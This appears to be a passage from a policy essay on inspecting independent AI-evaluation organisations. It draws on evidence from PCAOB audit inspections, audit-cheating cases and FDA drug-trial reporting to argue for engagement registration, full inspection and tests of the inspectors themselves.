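Kalkar and colleagues would give an IVO a deadline to correct minor problems. If its conclusions lacked support, the IVO would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. After serious or repeated deficiencies, the oversight body would pause the IVO's new assignments and review whether it should keep its designation. In the four-grade scheme, an evaluator should normally lose its accreditation for proven concealment or for repeatedly failing to correct omissions that change safety conclusions.

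That threat is weak if evaluators can work without accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues report that under SB 813, which California passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate IVOs, but developers do not have to use one. An evaluator that lost its designation could presumably still work for any developer willing to hire it.

Where accreditation does matter, an oversight body may hesitate to remove it because there are so few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose designating IVOs for particular kinds of work, which would let the body bar an evaluator from cybersecurity tests but not biological ones. It could also ban the individuals who concealed a result. If the developer demanded the omission, the oversight body should refer the developer to its own regulator.

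### A specimen entry

An entry for the network test, with invented names, might read:

> **Harrow Evaluations: report on Calder AI's model C-4.** *Harrow broke the complete-reporting rule by omitting results that change a safety conclusion.* It reported a 12 per cent success rate in a network-intrusion test but left out 90 apparently valid runs without explanation. Including them raises the rate to 14.5 per cent, too close to Calder's 15 per cent safeguard threshold to show that the model is below it. Inspectors found no evidence that Calder requested the omission. Harrow corrected its report on 2 June. Its reply follows.

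The 60 missing transcripts would need a separate entry for poor records, because Harrow cannot recover them by publishing a new figure.

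## What inspection has achieved in accounting and in drug trials

No oversight body has published a deficiency in an AI evaluator's work, so nobody can measure how evaluators would respond to one. Accounting has more than twenty years of experience with inspection, but drug trials provide better evidence on omitted results, because companies have to give their results to the FDA and researchers have compared its files with the published articles.

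### How auditors respond to inspection

It is hard to test whether PCAOB inspections improve audits, because the PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits listed companies, leaving none uninspected for comparison.

Some foreign governments have kept PCAOB inspectors out, which let Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux saw no difference between the two groups before inspections began. However, countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, and extra warnings are an improvement only if they were justified.

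DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used auditors' opinions on internal control for 2010 to 2013 to check whether clients deserved the adverse ones. Auditors issue an adverse opinion to tell investors that a company's safeguards against accounting errors have a serious weakness. For each accounting firm, DeFond and Lennox calculated how often inspectors had criticised its work on internal control, then counted the adverse opinions it issued afterwards. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

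Audit firms issued more adverse opinions after harsher inspection reports. The predicted chance that a client would receive one was 2.0 per cent at a firm with few criticisms (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 per cent at a firm with many (the 90th). After critical reports, auditors were also more likely to give adverse opinions to companies whose accounts contained important errors, so they weren't just being more cautious with everyone.

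An adverse opinion publicly reports bad news about the client who pays for it, and an auditor who issues one may lose that client. This makes the study the closest accounting evidence on whether inspection would encourage AI evaluators to report unwelcome results. In 2 per cent of the inspected audits, inspectors criticised how the auditor had judged the seriousness of a weakness it had already found, and adverse opinions rose after this kind of criticism too. But no inspector in the sample reported that an auditor had missed or concealed a weakness that definitely existed. The study therefore shows that auditors tested and judged more carefully, but it provides little evidence on whether inspection discourages them from deliberately staying silent about weaknesses they have found.

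Daniel Aobdia studied individual audits using confidential data from his two years working at the PCAOB. In *The impact of the pcaob individual engagement inspection process* (2018), he found that after inspectors criticised an audit, the firm put more effort into that audit and into others by the same office or partner. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), total hours on the criticised audit rose by 9 per cent the following year, compared with uninspected audits, and partners' hours rose by 20 per cent. Two years later, these clients were restating their accounts less often.

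Audits that passed inspection fell in quality the next year, and auditors spent fewer hours on them the year after that. These audits made up 72 per cent of those inspected. Aobdia suggests that auditors relaxed because the PCAOB was less likely to choose the same audit again soon, or because they concluded they had been doing more work than necessary. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back.

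Chance could explain part of both results. A team inspected in an unusually bad year would probably do better the next year anyway, and one inspected in an unusually good year would probably do worse. The increase in other audits by the same office is harder to explain this way. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi report a similar pattern in accounting firms' internal inspections. Teams went back to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. They worked harder after a bad one, but the client's accounts improved only where the PCAOB had not found the internal inspection programme deficient.

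### Whether investors noticed

Better audits should make investors trust company accounts more. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) measured this trust by how far share prices moved when a company's earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. The PCAOB first inspected different companies' auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies before and after their auditors were inspected. The main comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were not covered by the first inspections.

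Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun. To show how large the change was, Gipper and colleagues use a simple formula for the price response to each extra dollar of earnings that investors expect to last:

response = 1 + 1/r

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. If r is 10 per cent, the share price should rise by $11. Inspection added 0.788 to the measured response. Raising 11 to 11.788 has the same effect as lowering r from 10 to about 9.27 per cent, which would be valuable for a large company.

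The result has some weaknesses. It was not statistically significant when Gipper and colleagues counted from the end of the first, limited inspections in 2003, and became clear only after full inspections. The foreign companies were larger on average, although matching them by size and risk gave similar results. Gipper held a PCAOB research fellowship and Leuz advised the PCAOB. Gipper and colleagues do not claim that the benefits of inspection exceed its costs. Their study measures investors' beliefs, which could become more favorable even if audits did not improve.

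Other studies found weaker effects or none. DeFond and Lennox cite research in which firms did not lose much business after bad inspection reports, and interviews in which auditors described the findings as differences of professional judgement. They also cite a study of smaller firms that found no clear link between inspectors' criticism of going-concern work and the warnings those firms later issued. Inspectors rarely made this criticism, so the study had few cases to examine.

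Investors may also ignore inspection reports because the PCAOB conceals clients' names. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, studied accounting firms with so few clients that investors could work out which companies the inspection concerned. Those companies' share prices rose after a clean result and fell after a deficient one. Readers seem to use inspection results when they know whom they concern, which supports naming the developer and the model when an AI evaluator's report is found deficient.

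### Two cases of cheating

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. He brought confidential material with him, and someone still working at the PCAOB later helped KPMG obtain lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG staff went back over those audits, strengthened the working papers and in some cases did work they should have done earlier. At the time, firms had 45 days after releasing an audit report to complete the file, so an early list was especially useful.

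In early 2017 a KPMG partner who had received advance warning of an inspection reported the leak inside the firm, which told the regulators and dismissed several partners. PCAOB inspectors had not discovered the leak themselves. A third former partner later agreed to plead guilty, according to Compliance Week's *All Inspections articles*. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for altering past audit work using the stolen information and for cheating on internal training exams.

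The second case involved Deloitte's Brazilian firm and its 2010 audit of the airline Gol. Staff altered the working papers before a PCAOB inspection in 2012, and some gave false testimony when the PCAOB investigated. The investigation exposed the cover-up, and in 2016 the firm agreed to pay $8 million.

In both cases, inspectors who only read the file could have been reading a corrected version. To detect the changes, they would have needed a copy of the earlier file or proof of what it contained. Sending a code for each day's run log to a third party is meant to provide that proof. Inspecting every AI evaluation would also make a stolen inspection list worthless, because every evaluator would already expect an inspection. A leak about which transcripts the inspectors planned to read could still help an evaluator.

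### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

The most widely used measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits that the PCAOB lists in Part I.A of its inspection reports because the audit opinion lacked enough evidence. The figures in the table come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and the years are those of the inspections.

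| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, which doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall, also gives 26 per cent for the four largest firms in 2022. If their rate had followed its recent trend, it would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025. The essay puts the odds that luck produced the drop from 20 to 8 per cent at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation does not show whether audits improved, easier audits were selected for inspection, or inspectors became more lenient.

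The political background gives reason to suspect that the inspectors were lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. A law firm quoted in the essay told accounting firms that "there has never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The PCAOB had published an analysis with the previous year's improved results, but it published none with the new results in August 2026.

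Some of the improvement came before the new board, however, as the rate had already fallen to 20 per cent under the previous leadership. In September 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, said that early results from the new inspections showed fewer serious deficiencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). He told Thomson Reuters that he expected the rates to fall again (*Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, did not take office until February 2026. Botic did not say how large the fall would be, and the SEC had forced out the previous chair before Botic spoke, so inspectors may already have felt some pressure.

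Ho and Flook report that Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. That may be true, but the firm has an interest in this explanation, and it does not explain why firms that made no such investment also improved.

In October the PCAOB's staff published an analysis after all. It covered 780 audits at 143 firms, as Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports. The previous year's inspections had covered more than 800 audits at 171 firms, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The share of audits in Part I.A fell from 38 to 23 per cent overall, but not for every kind of firm:

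| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Small American firms improved a lot, which suggests that the PCAOB was not protecting only the largest and most influential firms. The rate for foreign network firms did not fall, as it should have if the PCAOB had become more lenient with everyone. Neither point is conclusive, because the PCAOB inspects different small firms each year and conditions differ between countries. Logothetis said that his staff were still trying to identify what had produced the results.

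A third possibility is that inspectors had been unusually strict a few years earlier. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* describes a slow decline in the largest firms' rates during the 2010s, followed by a sharp rise in the 2020s. Deloitte's rate was only 4 per cent in 2020. Audit firms have argued in private that the later rise partly reflected minor errors that would not previously have led to sanctions, according to an article reposted by caalley, a website for Indian accountants. If so, the rate could have fallen because the PCAOB returned to its earlier standard. Investors would still need to know this, because the fall would not then show that audits had improved.

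### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be the draft reports. If PCAOB inspectors had proposed findings against 20 per cent of the largest firms' audits and the board had published findings against 8 per cent, the suspicion raised in the essay would be right, unless the board could justify each removal. According to the essay, the board was more likely than the SEC to have removed findings, because the board normally publishes a redacted version of a disputed report while the SEC reviews it, and no redacted versions appeared this time. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but the essay argues that it probably would not prevent Congress from obtaining them.

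Drafts would not show whether inspectors had become more lenient before writing anything down. To test this, the PCAOB could take files from both years, hide the dates and original results, and ask one group of inspectors to grade them all. The group should again find far fewer deficiencies in the 2025 files if audits had improved, but similar numbers in both years if inspectors had only become more lenient. To distinguish reliably between deficiency rates of 20 and 8 per cent, the group would need to grade about 130 files from each year. The PCAOB should choose them from audits it originally selected at random, so that a change in its view of risk could not affect the comparison.

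Restatements could provide a later check, because a company whose auditor missed an important error may eventually have to correct its accounts. But errors can take years to emerge, and some never do.

On present evidence, audits at the largest firms probably improved, since the decline had begun and inspectors had seen it continuing before the new board arrived. Nobody outside the PCAOB and the SEC can tell how much of the last drop was real.

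### Competing plans for the PCAOB

PCAOB chair Logothetis has warned that the board could become obsolete unless it changes within three to five years (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns*, 2026). In July the board named 12 people to a new Inspections Modernization Council (Bramwell, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*, 2026). The board wants to look more at firms' quality control as a whole, but Logothetis has also said that using firms' own risk assessments could let it inspect more individual audits (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

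Other changes reduce the demands on accounting firms or the attention given to investors. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it voted to ease its new quality-control standard, which had not yet taken effect (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

Enforcement had already declined. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It had completed most of the 37 before the previous chair left in July.

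In an essay published by the Cato Institute, a former PCAOB board member goes further, recommending that Congress move the PCAOB's work into the SEC or, failing that, that the PCAOB inspect fewer audits at firms with effective quality control. The former member argues that inspectors record deficiencies when an auditor cannot show that a particular procedure was performed, even if the auditor reached the right conclusion, and cites as evidence that deficiency rates rose over the past decade while restatements declined. That pattern could mean that inspectors concentrated on paperwork, but it could also mean that inspections made auditors more careful or that companies made fewer mistakes.

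The essay also objects to the PCAOB's budget, which grew by 40 per cent over four years before a 9 per cent cut for 2026, and to its pursuit of minor offences. These cases made up about 27 per cent of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025, but only 6 per cent of the fines.

Others have criticised the PCAOB for being too weak. Sarah Williams, a former PCAOB deputy director, collects several such complaints in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* (2021). Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, supported having a PCAOB but wanted more aggressive enforcement. Another critic saw no sign that it had made any difference in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when companies with clean audit opinions collapsed or needed rescue.

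The PCAOB's limited independence is the more useful lesson for an AI oversight body. The PCAOB is a nonprofit with its own levy, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, so the SEC could still replace the board and cut the budget. The same arrangement would protect an AI oversight body from developers who disliked its findings, but not from the government.

### Results missing from drug-trial articles

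Studies of auditors can show that inspection changes behaviour, but they can't show how often a known result fails to reach the public. Studies of drug trials can, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA its trial plans and results, including those of failed trials. FDA reviewers analyse the data themselves, using the measure of success the company chose in advance. The FDA then publishes its reviews of approved drugs.

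*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these reviews with journal articles. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive, contrary to that view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
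| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The articles covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, appeared positive. Only 51 per cent of the trials in the FDA's files were positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the FDA's data did.

Of the 33 unfavourable results that were missing or misreported, 22 came from unpublished trials, so a check limited to published articles would have missed two-thirds of the cases. This strongly supports requiring AI evaluators to register each engagement before they know its results, and inspecting engagements that end without a report.

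The 11 misreported trials resemble softened findings. Many of the articles emphasised a different measure from the one in the original plan, which Turner and co-authors could detect because the FDA had the plans. They could not tell whether companies had never submitted the unpublished trials to journals or journals had rejected them, and they did not try to establish anyone's intent.

Turner and other co-authors repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials negative or questionable. Journal articles openly reported seven of those results, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. Two were published as positive and six were not published. Reporting had improved, perhaps because a 2007 law made companies register more trials and post their results, but comparing different drugs from different periods cannot prove that the law was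 the cause.

The FDA also inspects trial sites, but journal articles rarely mention the violations it finds. Seife's 2015 study covered 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including false information in 22 trials and inadequate records in 35. In one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, inspectors found serious violations at eight of the 16 sites they visited. The FDA judged the whole trial unreliable, but the journal article did not mention any of this.

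Such omissions can affect later research. Garmendia and co-authors (2019) looked at studies that pooled results from several trials, including a trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, in which the FDA had found falsified data at one site. Removing that trial changed the conclusion in about a third of the pooled analyses. Removing the whole trial probably overstates the effect of one bad site, but other researchers could not have made even this check without knowing about the inspection.

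### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

Turner's method would work for AI evaluations if inspectors had a complete list of engagements, a test plan written in advance and the original results. His figures can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators omit findings. Drug companies pay for trials of their own products and usually control the data, so their trials are more like a developer's tests of its own model. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a favourable result, although it may want to keep its access. Evaluators can also publish on their own websites, so a journal's lack of interest cannot explain a missing report.

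The accounting evidence suggests that AI evaluators would work more carefully after criticism. Aobdia's finding about audits that passed is a reason not to inspect an evaluator only once. If every engagement were inspected, a clean result would not lower the chance of another inspection, so evaluators would have one less reason to relax. They might still learn how little work is enough to pass.

An AI oversight body would find it very hard to measure its effect the way accounting researchers have. To detect a change as large as the one DeFond and Lennox found, from 2.0 to 5.2 per cent, it would need roughly 530 engagements from before inspections began and another 530 from afterwards. At 40 engagements a year, collecting both samples would take more than 26 years.

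Testing the inspectors would be faster. The oversight body could ask outside specialists to prepare 20 realistic files, each with a known result missing from the report, and mix them with sound files. If inspectors found 12 of the 20 omissions, their detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a plausible range of about 36 to 81 per cent. The specialists could prepare new files of similar difficulty each year. If the number of published deficiencies then fell while inspectors still found as many of the planted omissions, the evaluators' work would probably have improved. If inspectors missed more of them, or managers removed them from the draft findings, the oversight body would know that its standards had slipped.
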